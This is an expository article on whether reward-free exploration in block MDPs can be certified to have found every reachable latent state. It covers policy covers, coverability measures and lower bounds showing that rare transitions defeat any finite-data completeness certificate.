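# Certifying that reward-free exploration has found every reachable latent state

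## Latent states, exploration without reward, and what a certificate could claim

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trying actions in an environment and observing the results, usually in pursuit of a reward, a number that scores each outcome. In reward-free exploration, the agent first gathers data about an unknown environment without a reward, and people choose the task later. A model built from this data lists the situations the environment can be in and estimates how actions lead from one to another. A safety check of the model covers only the situations on that list. A certificate of completeness would guarantee, under stated assumptions and with a stated chance of error, that the list includes every situation the agent could reach.

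### Latent states and decoders

An agent usually can't see these situations directly and instead receives much richer observations. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a real robot arm that had nine positions and four actions (forward, backward, left, right). The camera images also contained a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys, so two images of the arm in the same position could look quite different. The effect of the next action depended only on the position. Researchers call the position a latent state and the camera image an observation.

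Most of the theory divides the agent's experience into episodes. An episode begins in a start state, the agent takes a fixed number H of actions, and the environment resets. Before each action, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action using its policy, a possibly randomized rule from observations to actions. Theorists also sort the latent states into layers, one for each step, so that a given state can occur at only one point in an episode. An arm position that can come up at both step 3 and step 7 counts as two states. This loses no generality, because one can always include the step number in the state. Resets are a demanding requirement for a physical robot. Lamb and colleagues did without them, but had to assume that the arm can get from any position to any other in a bounded number of steps, which excludes a robot that jams or breaks.

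Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, gave this kind of environment its name, the block Markov decision process or block MDP. It has a finite set S of latent states, a finite set A of actions, and a set X of observations that may be infinite. When the agent takes action a in latent state s, the next latent state s′ comes up with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the environment then emits an observation x with probability q(x | s′). Up to here the definition fits many processes with hidden states. The block assumption adds that no observation can come from two different latent states:

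q(x | s) > 0 and q(x | s′) > 0 only if s = s′.

The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one per latent state, and a function φ*: X → S, the true decoder, maps each observation to its latent state. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics*, call this property decodability and say that it makes the learning problem statistically tractable. According to *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), the block MDP is the most studied model of its family.

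The agent does not know φ*, so it must use data to find a good decoder in a class of candidates, such as the functions that some neural network can compute. A perfect decoder would replace each image with its latent state, reducing the problem to a small table of states, actions and transition probabilities, which older methods explore efficiently.

An imperfect decoder can lose states that the agent has visited. The decoder assigns every observation to some entry on its list, so if a latent state has no entry, its observations are counted towards another state without any error message. Lamb and colleagues saw this with a simpler training method, which predicts the action between two consecutive images. It merged three distant arm positions (centre-left, centre and centre-right) into one.

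The same environment can also be described with different sets of latent states. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) redescribes one latent state as two, one that emits 80% of its images and one that emits the rest, with the same dynamics otherwise. No data could distinguish the two descriptions. A list of states can therefore be complete only up to such splits, and Misra and colleagues remove the ambiguity by treating observations with the same forward and backward dynamics as one state.

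Decodability can fail outright. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and trained safety filters to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary colour camera shows temperature poorly. The filter trained on colour images alone failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials, while the one with an added infrared camera succeeded in all 20. When a sensor cannot distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one, the block MDP is the wrong model, and a certificate that relies on it is of little use.

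### Exploration before there is a task

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the work into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs episodes without any reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, possibly one chosen by an adversary, and must compute a near-optimal policy from the stored data with no further access to the environment. The motive was that engineers often rewrite a reward function many times before the agent behaves as intended, and each rewrite would otherwise require new data. Preparing for every reward multiplies the number of episodes by roughly the number of states, compared with learning for one reward known in advance. In block MDPs, the usual goal of the exploration phase is a policy cover, a set of policies that together reach every latent state about as often as possible.

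The resulting model could also be used for verification. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should build "verifiable world models", abstractions learned from interaction that formal methods can analyze. The classic formal method is model checking, which searches the whole state space of a finite model and can show, for example, that no path in it ends in a collision. In *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) explain that such a result carries over to the real system if every real state and every real one-step transition has a counterpart in the model. A missing state violates both conditions, because the model also lacks every transition into that state. Model checking would still cover every state in the model, but its result would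 be the same whether the missing state was harmless or dangerous.

Formal proof has the same problem. In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent learn the rules of a puzzle game by playing it, then write a computer-checked proof that nobody could win a level within a given number of moves. All six runs produced valid proofs, but in two of them the proven minimum was wrong for the actual game. One run put the minimum at 47 moves when the shortest real win took 36. Its reasoning was correct, but the agent had attributed a failed shot to limited range when the terrain was the cause, so its rules left out transitions that the winning route used.

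The model's own uncertainty is of limited use as a warning signal. *World Action Verifier* (2026) points out that such checks often share the model's blind spots, and they are much less reliable in the under-explored regions where they matter most.

### How reachable a state is

Any certificate needs a measure of how hard a state is to reach. For a latent state s, the maximum reaching probability is

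η(s) = max over π of P_π(the episode visits s),

where P_π is the probability when the agent follows policy π for the whole episode. (Du and colleagues write μ(s) for it, Jin and colleagues λ(s).) If η(s) = 0.3, then an agent with full knowledge of the environment, and no aim except getting to s, would get there in three episodes out of ten. The quantity is thus a fact about the environment, whatever any particular agent has managed to explore. The hardest state sets the minimum reachability:

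η_min = min over s of η(s).

Du and colleagues note that η_min is always positive, since there are finitely many latent states and one can leave out those that no policy reaches. This argument does not give a known positive lower bound on η_min.

Because the data are random, a guarantee also carries a confidence level, 1 − δ. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) surveys the standard form, in which the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ after a specified number of episodes. This means that if the entire exploration were repeated many times in the same environment, with new data each time, the guarantee would fail in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions in the long run. The probability that a particular finished list is complete is a different quantity, and calculating it would require a prior over environments. Since the agent does not know which environment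 it is in, the guarantee must hold in every environment that the assumptions allow.

### Three different claims

A latent state is unlisted if some policy can reach it but it is not on the list, and U is the set of unlisted states. A certificate could claim any of the following.

- (a) Complete discovery: every state with η(s) > 0 is on the list, so U is empty.
- (b) Discovery above a threshold: every state with η(s) ≥ ε is on the list.
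- (c) Bounded residual: an episode enters U with probability at most ε, either under one given policy or under every policy.

Claim (a) implies the other two for any positive ε. Data alone cannot establish it, because η(s) can be positive but arbitrarily small. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove a similar result for a related certificate in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*. They show that a single rare transition can make any sample size insufficient if that size was fixed without knowing the transition's probability.

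Claim (b) is common in the theory. Jin and colleagues guarantee coverage of "significant" states, which some policy reaches with at least a chosen probability, and *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) still restricts its guarantee to significant combinations of state, action and step. If ε is no larger than η_min, claim (b) becomes claim (a), so a known lower bound on η_min is very useful.

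The every-policy version of (c) gives a threshold guarantee at once. Take any unlisted state u and the policy π_u that reaches it best:

η(u) = P_{π_u}(visit u) ≤ P_{π_u}(enter U) ≤ ε.

So every state with η(s) above ε is on the list. In the other direction there is a loss. If (b) holds and U is not empty, then for any policy π

P_π(enter U) ≤ Σ_{u in U} P_π(visit u) ≤ Σ_{u in U} η(u) < |U| · ε.

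The factor |U| can be large enough to matter. Suppose some action leads at random to one of 500 unlisted states, each with probability 0.0009, and no policy reaches any of them more often. With ε = 0.001, claim (b) holds, yet a policy that takes this action in every episode leaves the list 45% of the time. Nobody can count the unlisted states, but a known cap on the total number of latent states also caps |U|. Jin and colleagues allow for a sum of this sort by setting their threshold at ε/(2NH²) to lose at most ε of reward with N states and H steps.

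The one-policy version of (c) is much weaker, since a state that π never visits adds nothing to the residual under π. Peper and colleagues use the corresponding argument for transitions. If the unseen transitions have total probability below β, every transition with probability β or more has already been seen. But these probabilities are for starting points sampled uniformly, so the conclusion covers only transitions that are common under that sampling, and may miss one that an agent could bring about on purpose.

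### Two ways for a state to stay hidden

Suppose an arm makes ten action choices per episode, with four actions available each time. Exactly one of the 4^10 = 1,048,576 action sequences leads to a latent state L, and it does so with certainty. After each of the first nine actions in that sequence, the arm is in a different latent state, called a prefix state. Any wrong action puts the arm in a failed state, one per layer, from which every action leads to the next failed state. A wrong first action instead leads, with probability 1 in 10,000, to a state R, and from there the arm joins the failed states. The 22 latent states are the start, nine prefix states, L, ten failed states and R.

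Here η(L) = 1, because the policy that plays the right sequence always reaches L. No policy reaches R with probability greater than 1 in 10,000, so η(R) = 0.0001. Every other state has η of at least 0.9999, so η_min is also 0.0001.

L is hard to find because the agent must choose the right actions, whereas reaching R depends on chance. An agent that acts at random reaches L about once in a million episodes, and after a million episodes it still has a 39% chance of having missed it. (Misra and colleagues tested their algorithm on a much harder problem, in which random search finds the best reward with probability 10^-100.) *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (van Vuren, Sloothaak and colleagues, 2025) analyses environments that random actions do cover, but only because any action there can lead from any state to every other with comparable probability.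 An agent with a perfect decoder can find L within 76 episodes, barring a chance visit to R, by trying all four actions from the start and then all four from each of the two known states in each of the next nine layers. No method can find R this reliably, because even the best possible agent needs 10,000 episodes on average to reach it once.

Suppose that exploration has found everything except R. Claim (a) is false, but at ε = 0.001 claim (b) holds, and so does claim (c) for every policy. Now suppose that the list includes R and lacks only L. Claim (b) fails at every threshold, and the residual under the worst policy is 1, because an agent that plays the right sequence leaves the list in every episode. Under the random policy, however, about 1 episode in a million enters an unlisted state, compared with 75 in a million for the list without R. An auditor who tested only with random actions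 would wrongly prefer the list without L, and later training on a task that rewards L could produce a policy that plays the sequence the audit almost never sampled.

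## Policy covers: being able to reach every state

The list records that a latent state exists, but the agent has to visit the state many times to estimate what an action does there or to train the decoder to recognize its images. The environment resets after every episode, so the agent has to reach the state again each time. In the arm example, an agent that found L by acting at random would need about a million more episodes, on average, to see it again if it kept acting at random. If it had stored the sequence of actions, it could return in every episode.

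A policy cover lets an agent return to every state in scope. Du and colleagues explain that the agent can run each policy in turn to collect observations at all sufficiently reachable states, then use these data to compute a good policy for any reward. They look for a small cover, typically with a number of policies proportional to the number of latent states.

### Three definitions of a cover

Misra and colleagues call a policy that reaches s with the maximum probability η(s) a homing policy for s. Such a policy never needs to randomize. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for arriving in s and 0 otherwise, a policy's expected reward is its probability of reaching s. Working backwards from the last step, we can pick an action with the highest expected reward for each observation, and a random choice cannot do better. A homing policy for a latent state also maximizes the probability of seeing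 each image of that state, so the number of policies needed depends on the number of latent states, not the number of images.

One homing policy per latent state would make a perfect cover. With finite data, a learner can only approximate these policies, and researchers use three definitions of an acceptable approximation.

- Additive ε-cover, from Du and colleagues: for every state s, some policy in the set reaches s with probability at least η(s) − ε.
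- Multiplicative α-cover, from Misra and colleagues: for every state s, some policy in the set reaches s with probability at least α·η(s).
- (α, ε)-cover, from Mhammedi and colleagues: for every state s with η(s) ≥ ε, some policy in the set reaches s with probability at least α·η(s).

The (α, ε)-cover becomes the multiplicative cover when ε = 0. The table shows how often the best policy in the set must reach a state under each definition, for α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01. It includes L and R from the arm example and a state just above the threshold.

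| State | η(s) | Additive | Multiplicative | (α, ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just above the threshold | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| R | 0.0001 | no requirement | 0.00005 | excluded |

For R the additive bound is 0.0001 − 0.01, a negative number, so every set of policies satisfies it, including a set that never reaches R. The (α, ε)-definition explicitly excludes R. Only the multiplicative definition requires some policy to reach R, in at least 1 episode out of 20,000. An agent searching for such a policy needs tens of thousands of episodes to distinguish it from one that never reaches R. Mhammedi and colleagues introduced their threshold because they do not assume that every state is reachable with some minimum probability, and leaving out states this rare reduces the reward on any later task only slightly.

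The additive definition is the strictest for states that are easy to reach, but reaching a state with probability 0.5 instead of 0.99 matters little for collecting data, since it only doubles the number of episodes needed. For rare states, the additive and (α, ε)-definitions are similar. If η(s) ≥ 2ε, then η(s) − ε ≥ η(s)/2, so every additive ε-cover is also a (1/2, 2ε)-cover.

*Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* (Mhammedi, Block and colleagues, 2023) defines a randomized cover, in which the agent draws a policy at random before each episode and the average probability of reaching s must be at least α·η(s). (The paper works with a wider class of environments than block MDPs, one that allows a continuum of states.) The policies that can be drawn form an ordinary cover with the same α, but drawing uniformly from an ordinary cover of n policies guarantees only α/n. With 22 policies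 and α = 1/2, an agent that draws uniformly is guaranteed to reach L in only 1 episode out of 44 on average. The agent can avoid this loss for a listed state by running the policy meant for it, but the smaller figure applies to an unlisted state because nobody knows which policy that is.

### Why good policies do not extend from layer to layer

Taking the homing policies for one layer, appending each possible action, and keeping the policies that best reach the next layer does not always produce a policy cover. Misra and colleagues give an example with three actions in which the homing policy for a state two steps from the start begins with action a1, but no homing policy for the states in between does.

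The following layout has this property. From the start, action a1 leads to X or Y with probability 0.5 each. Action a2 leads to X with probability 0.8 and to Z with 0.2, and a3 leads to Y with probability 0.8 and to Z with 0.2. Every action from X or Y leads to G, and no action from Z does.

The best way to reach X is a2, the best way to reach Y is a3, and either will do for Z. If the agent follows any of these policies, it reaches G with probability 0.8, whatever action it takes next. If it starts with a1, it reaches G every time. But a search that keeps only the best policies for X, Y and Z has already discarded a1, because a1 always leads to either X or Y but is a mediocre way to reach a specific one.

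A single 20% loss is tolerable, but the losses compound if G is the start of another copy of the same structure, and so on. After four copies, the extended policies reach the final state with probability 0.8^4 ≈ 0.41, which is too low for a multiplicative 1/2-cover. After ten copies, the probability is about 0.11. The true maximum is 1 for any number of copies.

The homing policies for X, Y and Z are still useful for gathering data, because they visit all three states often enough for the agent to learn that X and Y lead to G and Z does not. The agent can then choose all of its actions again, including the first, to reach G. Layer-by-layer algorithms therefore use the covers of earlier layers to collect data, then optimize a whole new policy for each new state.

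### Why a cover is not a certificate

Suppose a trustworthy source tells the learner that a set of 22 policies is a (1/2, 0.01)-cover of the arm's environment. The learner could then establish claim (b), discovery above a threshold, by running every policy many times. For each state with η(s) ≥ 0.01, at least one policy reaches it with probability 0.005 or more. Running every policy for 2,000 episodes therefore misses that state with probability at most 0.995^2000, about 1 in 23,000. Summed over all 22 states, the chance of missing any of them is below 0.1%. If the decoder gives each visited state its own entry, the list would then contain every state above the threshold with probability greater than 99.9%.

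The learner has no such source. All three definitions begin with "for every state s", which means every state of the true environment. The learner can't even write down the inequality it would have to check for a state that isn't on its list.

Coverage is also hard to certify for listed states. The learner can run a policy and estimate how often it reaches a listed state s, but it must compare that estimate with η(s), the maximum probability of reaching s under any policy. Data from known policies can only bound η(s) from below, because the best route to s may pass through states that are not on the list. If the known routes reach s in 20% of episodes and an undiscovered one reaches it every time, the known policies fail as a 1/2-cover, but the learner cannot detect this from its data.

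A set of policies can also perfectly cover a state that nobody has seen. Any list of the arm's states would include the failed state that follows a wrong first action, and the homing policy for that failed state starts with a wrong action. This policy reaches R with probability 0.0001, which is exactly η(R), so the set satisfies the multiplicative definition for R with α = 1. But after 1,000 episodes of this policy, there is still a 90% chance that R has never appeared.

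This happens because R and the failed state arise from the same actions in the same proportions. Misra and colleagues prove that policies rank in the same order for reaching either of two observations related in this way, so the best policy for one is also the best for the other. In the arm example the two states also have the same future, so Misra and colleagues would merge them rather than count R as a separate state. R needs its own entry only if something besides the dynamics sets it apart, for example if the arm strikes a bystander there.

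Algorithms that provably return a cover rely on conditions that the learner cannot check from the output. Misra and colleagues prove that their method returns a 1/2-cover of every layer with probability at least 1 − δ if the user enters a number no larger than η_min. In the arm example, a user who entered 0.001 when η_min is 0.0001 would lose the guarantee for all 22 states, including those that are easy to reach. The algorithm would still return a set of policies, with no sign that the condition had failed.

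Their experiments also produced a good cover alongside a faulty list. In a simulated lock with 100 steps, the algorithm reached late states about as reliably as early ones and consistently found a near-optimal policy, but it made one error in the list, merging two states with different dynamics into one entry. The error did not harm the policies because the algorithm does not plan with its learned model, but a safety check of that model would have used the merged entry.

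### Measuring coverage without a list of states

Some coverage measures use only observations and policies, so they do not need a list of latent states. They would suit a certificate if a learner could compute them from its data and a good value limited what exploration could have missed.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced coverability. Let d_h^π(x, a) be the probability that an agent following π sees observation x at step h and takes action a. Suppose that someone collects a data set in which this pair has frequency μ_h(x, a). The ratio d_h^π(x, a)/μ_h(x, a) says how much more often the policy meets the pair than the data do. Coverability is the smallest worst-case ratio that any data distribution could achieve, even one designed with full knowledge of the environment:

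C_cov = min over μ of max over π, h, x, a of d_h^π(x, a) / μ_h(x, a).

Xie and colleagues show that this equals a sum of reaching probabilities:

C_cov = max over h of Σ_{x, a} max over π of d_h^π(x, a).

If no ratio exceeds C, then the maximum of d_h^π(x, a) over policies is at most C·μ_h(x, a) for every pair. The frequencies μ_h add up to 1, so the sum of these maxima over all pairs is at most C. Choosing μ_h proportional to the maxima makes the largest ratio equal to their sum.

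In a block MDP, the images of a latent state s together contribute η(s) for each action, because the same policy is best for reaching all of them. The sum for one layer is the number of actions times the total of η(s) over that layer's states. Coverability is therefore at most the number of latent states times the number of actions, however many images there are. Xie and colleagues used coverability to prove that an existing algorithm learns efficiently whenever C_cov is small, under an assumption about the functions it uses to predict reward. The algorithm does not require C_cov or the ideal data distribution as input.

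A learner cannot compute the true value from its data, since the sum includes states it has not found. Knowing the true value would not show whether any states are missing either. For the arm, the layer after the first action contains a prefix state with η = 1, the failed state with η = 0.9999, and R with η = 0.0001. These add up to 2, and with four actions C_cov is 8. If R did not exist, the failed state would have η = 1 and C_cov would still be 8. Deleting L would not change C_cov either, because earlier layers already give 8. Low coverability means that the environment is easy to explore in principle, but the learner's list can still lack L, which some policy reaches in every episode.

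L1-coverage, which Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, proposed, grades a particular collection of policies. Let p be a lottery over policies, and d_h^p the resulting average of their probabilities. The L1-coverage of p at step h is

Ψ_h(p) = max over π of E_π[ d_h^π(x, a) / (d_h^p(x, a) + ε·d_h^π(x, a)) ],

where E_π is the average over what an agent following π encounters. Lower is better. The value is small if every policy spends most of its time on pairs that p also visits reasonably often, and the parameter ε stops very rare pairs from dominating. Because of the ε term, the value can never exceed 1/ε.

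A low true value does limit what is missing. Amortila and colleagues prove an inequality that carries averages under p over to any other policy. Applied to the function that equals 1 on the set U of unlisted states and 0 elsewhere, it gives

P_π(in U at step h) ≤ 2·√(Ψ_h(p) · P_p(in U at step h)) + Ψ_h(p)·ε.

This would turn a residual bound for one policy into a bound for every policy, which an audit with random actions cannot do. However, the square root makes the new bound much looser. With Ψ_h(p) = 8, ε = 0.0001 and a residual of 1 in 100,000 under p, the bound for other policies is about 1.9% per step, or up to 19% over ten steps.

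However, the inequality needs the true value of Ψ_h(p), which involves a maximum over all policies in the true environment. Amortila and colleagues note that evaluating such an objective may be impossible without exploring first. A value computed in a learned model can be badly wrong. Suppose the decoder assigns the images of every prefix state to the failed state of the same layer. The model then has one state per layer, and random actions seem to cover it very well, with Ψ_h(p) about 4 at every step when ε = 0.001. In the true environment, the value at the tenth step is about 999, close to the maximum of 1,000, because random play almost never follows the correct sequence that far. With the model's value, the inequality would suggest that no policy has more than a 1.2% chance of being in an unlisted state at the tenth step, but the policy that plays the correct sequence is always in one.

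Amortila and colleagues also show that the best achievable Ψ_h(p) is never larger than coverability. For the arm, some lottery therefore has a value of at most 8, but the learner cannot tell from this bound whether its own lottery's value is close to 8.

Two objectives from 2026 are easier to compute. Both concern a policy's occupancy, the share of time it spends in each state or on each state-action pair. In *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026) weight each state-action pair by its importance, μ(s, a), and favor policies whose occupancy d(s, a) is large where the weight is large. A parameter ρ sets how much the worst-covered pairs count. At ρ = 1 the objective is Σ μ(s, a)·log d(s, a), and as ρ grows the objective approaches minimizing the largest ratio μ(s, a)/d(s, a).

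An agent can estimate this objective by counting visits, but the sum runs over a finite set of states that the user supplies. If a listed pair has never occurred, its logarithm makes the objective minus infinity. An unlisted state adds no term, so the objective may be high while L is missing. The algorithm that Gu and colleagues analyse also takes the true transition probabilities as given, and it considers only occupancies that give every listed pair at least a fixed positive share of time. This restriction is close to a minimum reachability assumption.

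*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) uses an objective that needs no weights. For a finite set of states, it minimizes Σ d(s)², the probability that two independent draws from the occupancy d give the same state. For images, it replaces "the same state" with a learned measure of similarity. The agent can estimate the objective from its data through a learned transition model, but a low value does not bound the number of reachable states the policy misses. For example, a policy that divides its time evenly among 100 states scores 0.01 whether the environment has 100 reachable states or a million.

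Their first version of the estimate also had a flaw that affects unseen states. For actions far from any data, the learned model predicted nothing, and the objective gave this outcome a low penalty. Pratticò and colleagues therefore added a virtual "sink" state that absorbs whatever part of a prediction the data do not support, with a penalty that the designer sets. They tested it in a multi-room environment, deliberately refitting the model to only the latest batch of data each time. The agent kept oscillating among the first rooms without the sink, but with it the agent moved on to new rooms and still covered the old ones.

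Of these measures, the probability assigned to the sink comes closest to estimating the unknown, and a learner can compute it. But it reflects how far a state and action are from the data, not how likely they are to lead somewhere new. It would be high for an action the arm has never tried. For a wrong first action, which the arm has tried thousands of times, it would be close to zero, even if R had never come up.

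## Why finite data alone cannot rule out an undiscovered state

Suppose the agent in the arm example has found every state except R and then runs thousands of episodes without finding a new one. However many more it runs, the data alone cannot prove that its list of states is complete, because an environment with one more state could have produced exactly the same data.

### Two environments, one data set

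Let E be an environment with no states beyond those on the list. Let E′ be a copy of E with one extra state, u. At some point in an episode of E′, the agent may by chance reach u instead of the state it would have reached in E. In the arm example, E lacks R, so a wrong first action always leads to the failed state, and E′ includes R. The argument has four premises.

1. In E′, an episode enters u with probability at most p, whatever policy the agent follows.
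2. Until the agent first enters u, E′ behaves exactly like E.
3. The learner decides whether to declare the list complete from its data alone, perhaps with some coin tosses of its own.
4. Nothing the learner knows beforehand excludes E′, however small p is.

By premise 1, all n episodes in E′ miss u with probability at least (1 − p)^n. If both environments run with the same random draws, then by premise 2 their data sets are identical unless an episode in E′ reaches u. The data sets are therefore identical with probability at least (1 − p)^n, and by premise 3 identical data lead to the same verdict.

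A useful test should declare E complete with high probability, say at least 1 − δ, because E really is complete. The test then withholds this verdict with probability at most δ. So with probability at least (1 − p)^n − δ, it declares E complete and the data from E′ are the same. In that case it also declares E′ complete, which is false:

P(the test declares E′ complete) ≥ (1 − p)^n − δ.

If the learner knew p, it could choose n large enough to make the right-hand side small. But by premise 4 it does not know p, and for every n there is a p so small that (1 − p)^n is close to 1. With n = 1 million episodes, δ = 0.05 and p = 1 in 100 million, the test wrongly declares E′ complete at least 94% of the time.

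Suppose a test's chance of issuing a false certificate is at most δ in every environment. By the same inequality, its chance of certifying E is at most δ + 1 − (1 − p)^n. This holds for every positive p, however small, so the chance is at most δ. At 95% confidence, the test would certify a complete list at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and certifying at random with probability 5%.

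A perfect decoder would not help, since the data contain no image of u to decode. Letting the data determine when to stop, for example after a long run without discoveries, would not help either. If such a rule certified E with probability greater than δ, then for some finite m it would certify E within m episodes with probability greater than δ. The argument then applies with m in place of n.

### Why clever exploration finds L but not R

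Premise 1 already covers a learner that chooses each policy based on everything it has seen so far. Whatever happened in the first k episodes, the policy it follows in the next one misses u with probability at least 1 − p. Multiplying over n episodes gives the same lower bound, (1 − p)^n, on the probability of never reaching u.

Choosing badly only makes things worse. An agent that keeps practising the sequence to L, for example, never enters R at all.

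*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives the learner even more freedom. For each sample, the learner can pick any state and action based on all earlier samples, without having to travel to that state first. The lower bound on the number of samples still grows without limit as the hidden transition becomes rarer. For the arm, starting anywhere would save the nine steps after the first action, but the learner would still need about as many tries at that first action.

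L is different because some policy reaches it every time, so premise 1 fails for any p below 1. The layer-by-layer search that finds L within 76 episodes would need at most 796 in a 100-step version of the arm, again barring a chance visit to R. Blind search would take about 10^60 episodes on average.

No such search can shorten the wait for R. The same problem would arise with L if the last correct action led there only once in 10,000 tries. The layer-by-layer search would quickly bring the agent to the right place, but the agent could then only repeat the action and wait.

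### How long a state can stay unseen

Suppose the agent starts every episode with a wrong action, so that R has its best chance of appearing. After 10,000 episodes, the probability that R has never appeared is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Reducing this to 5% takes about 30,000 episodes, and reducing it to 1% takes about 46,000. The table shows the same calculation for rarer states.

| Episodes | η = 1 in 10,000 (R) | η = 1 in 1 million | η = 1 in 100 million |
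|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 97.0% | 99.97% |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 37% | 99.0% |

The figure of 30,000 is an instance of the "rule of three". Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ≈ 3/p, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Conversely, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, 3/n is an upper limit for its probability with 95% confidence.

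The rule is best known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also require the rule when a side effect has not appeared in any trial. The article warns that the rule can overstate the frequency of an unobserved side effect.

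*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that 167 patients received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. The old agent was known to cause them in 0.15% of patients, so 167 patients are too few to show that the new agent is as safe. That would take about 2,000 patients without a serious reaction.

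The limit 3/n shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. Enough episodes can therefore show that unlisted states are rare under the policies the agent has run, which is a form of claim (c), bounded residual. Claim (a), complete discovery, requires the probability of reaching an unlisted state to be exactly zero under every policy.

### The same obstacle with known states

The result of Akshay and colleagues on rare transitions applies even to a learner that starts with a complete list of states. The learner only has to certify that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1. The certificate is a ranking supermartingale, a function that gives each state a nonnegative rank. Outside the target, the rank must fall by at least a fixed positive amount per step on average. Since the rank can't fall below zero, the policy must reach the target with probability 1.

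Their example has three states. From q0 the process moves to q1 with probability 1 − c. From q1 it moves to the target q2 with probability r and otherwise stays put. (The paper writes p for c and ε for r.) However small r is, the process eventually reaches q2, so a valid certificate exists. But until the move from q1 to q2 occurs, the data are the same as they would be if q1 were a dead end, in which case there is no valid certificate. Lemma 1 in the paper gives the number of samples needed to produce a correct certificate with probability 1 − δ:

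N ≥ 1 + log(δ/(1 − c)) / log(1 − r).

With c = 0, r = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 30,000, the same as for R. It grows without limit as r shrinks, so no sample size calculated only from the number of states, the number of actions and δ can be enough (Theorem 3).

The lemma assumes that the learner won't guess. The ranks 2, 1 and 0 for q0, q1 and q2 form a valid certificate for every positive r, so a learner that always gave this answer would be right in the example without any data, but wrong if q1 were a dead end.

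Corollary 2 shows that checking a certificate supplied by someone else is no easier than producing one. A checker that receives the ranks 2, 1 and 0 must accept them if r is positive and reject them if r is zero, but the two cases look identical until the rare move occurs.

The learner in this example knows that q2 exists and only needs to find out whether the process can reach it. An agent with an incomplete list of states doesn't even know that the missing states exist. Even given a list of all conceivable latent states, it would still have to determine which are reachable, and it could miss one that is reached only through a sufficiently rare transition. The positive results of Akshay and colleagues rely on p_min, a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability, which excludes such transitions by assumption.

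### Goals in temporal logic

Rare transitions also limit what an agent can learn to do. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for goals that concern a whole run, such as "eventually reach h" or "never enter q". A goal is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if, in any environment, a learner can find a near-optimal policy with high probability from a number of samples that does not depend on the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable only if it is settled within a fixed number of steps.

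In the simplest example, the agent waits in a state g and has two actions. One leads to h with probability p, the other leads to q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. A twin environment swaps the effects of the two actions. The goal is to reach h eventually, and an agent that always takes the right action does so with probability 1. But until the agent has left g, it has no information about which action is right.

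For any policy, the probabilities of success in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be near-optimal in both. Yang and colleagues derive the bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

The argument with E and E′ leads to the same expression. If a test errs with probability at most δ in each environment, then (1 − p)^n − δ ≤ δ, so (1 − p)^n ≤ 2δ.

Existing LTL learning algorithms were also tested on this example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. For each p, the success rate rose from 0 towards 1 as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p needed more samples to reach the same rate. Since p is unknown in practice, a user can't tell how many samples a given environment will need.

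Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that safety goals, which require that something bad never happens, are not PAC-learnable. In their proof, one of two options is always safe and the other fails with a tiny probability r at each step. A twin environment again swaps the two. The first K samples show no failure with probability at least (1 − r)^K. A failure that has the same positive probability at every step will eventually occur, so the wrong option meets the safety goal with probability 0 and the right one with probability 1.

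A rare transition can also have a large effect on ordinary reachability. In *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) consider a process that has so far moved back and forth between two states, t and u. If u had an unseen transition to a goal state, however improbable, the process would eventually take it, and the overall probability of reaching the goal would rise from 0.5 to 1. To deal with this, they assume a known p_min. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) make the same assumption in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, and note that properties of unlimited runs can't be analysed without some information about the system.

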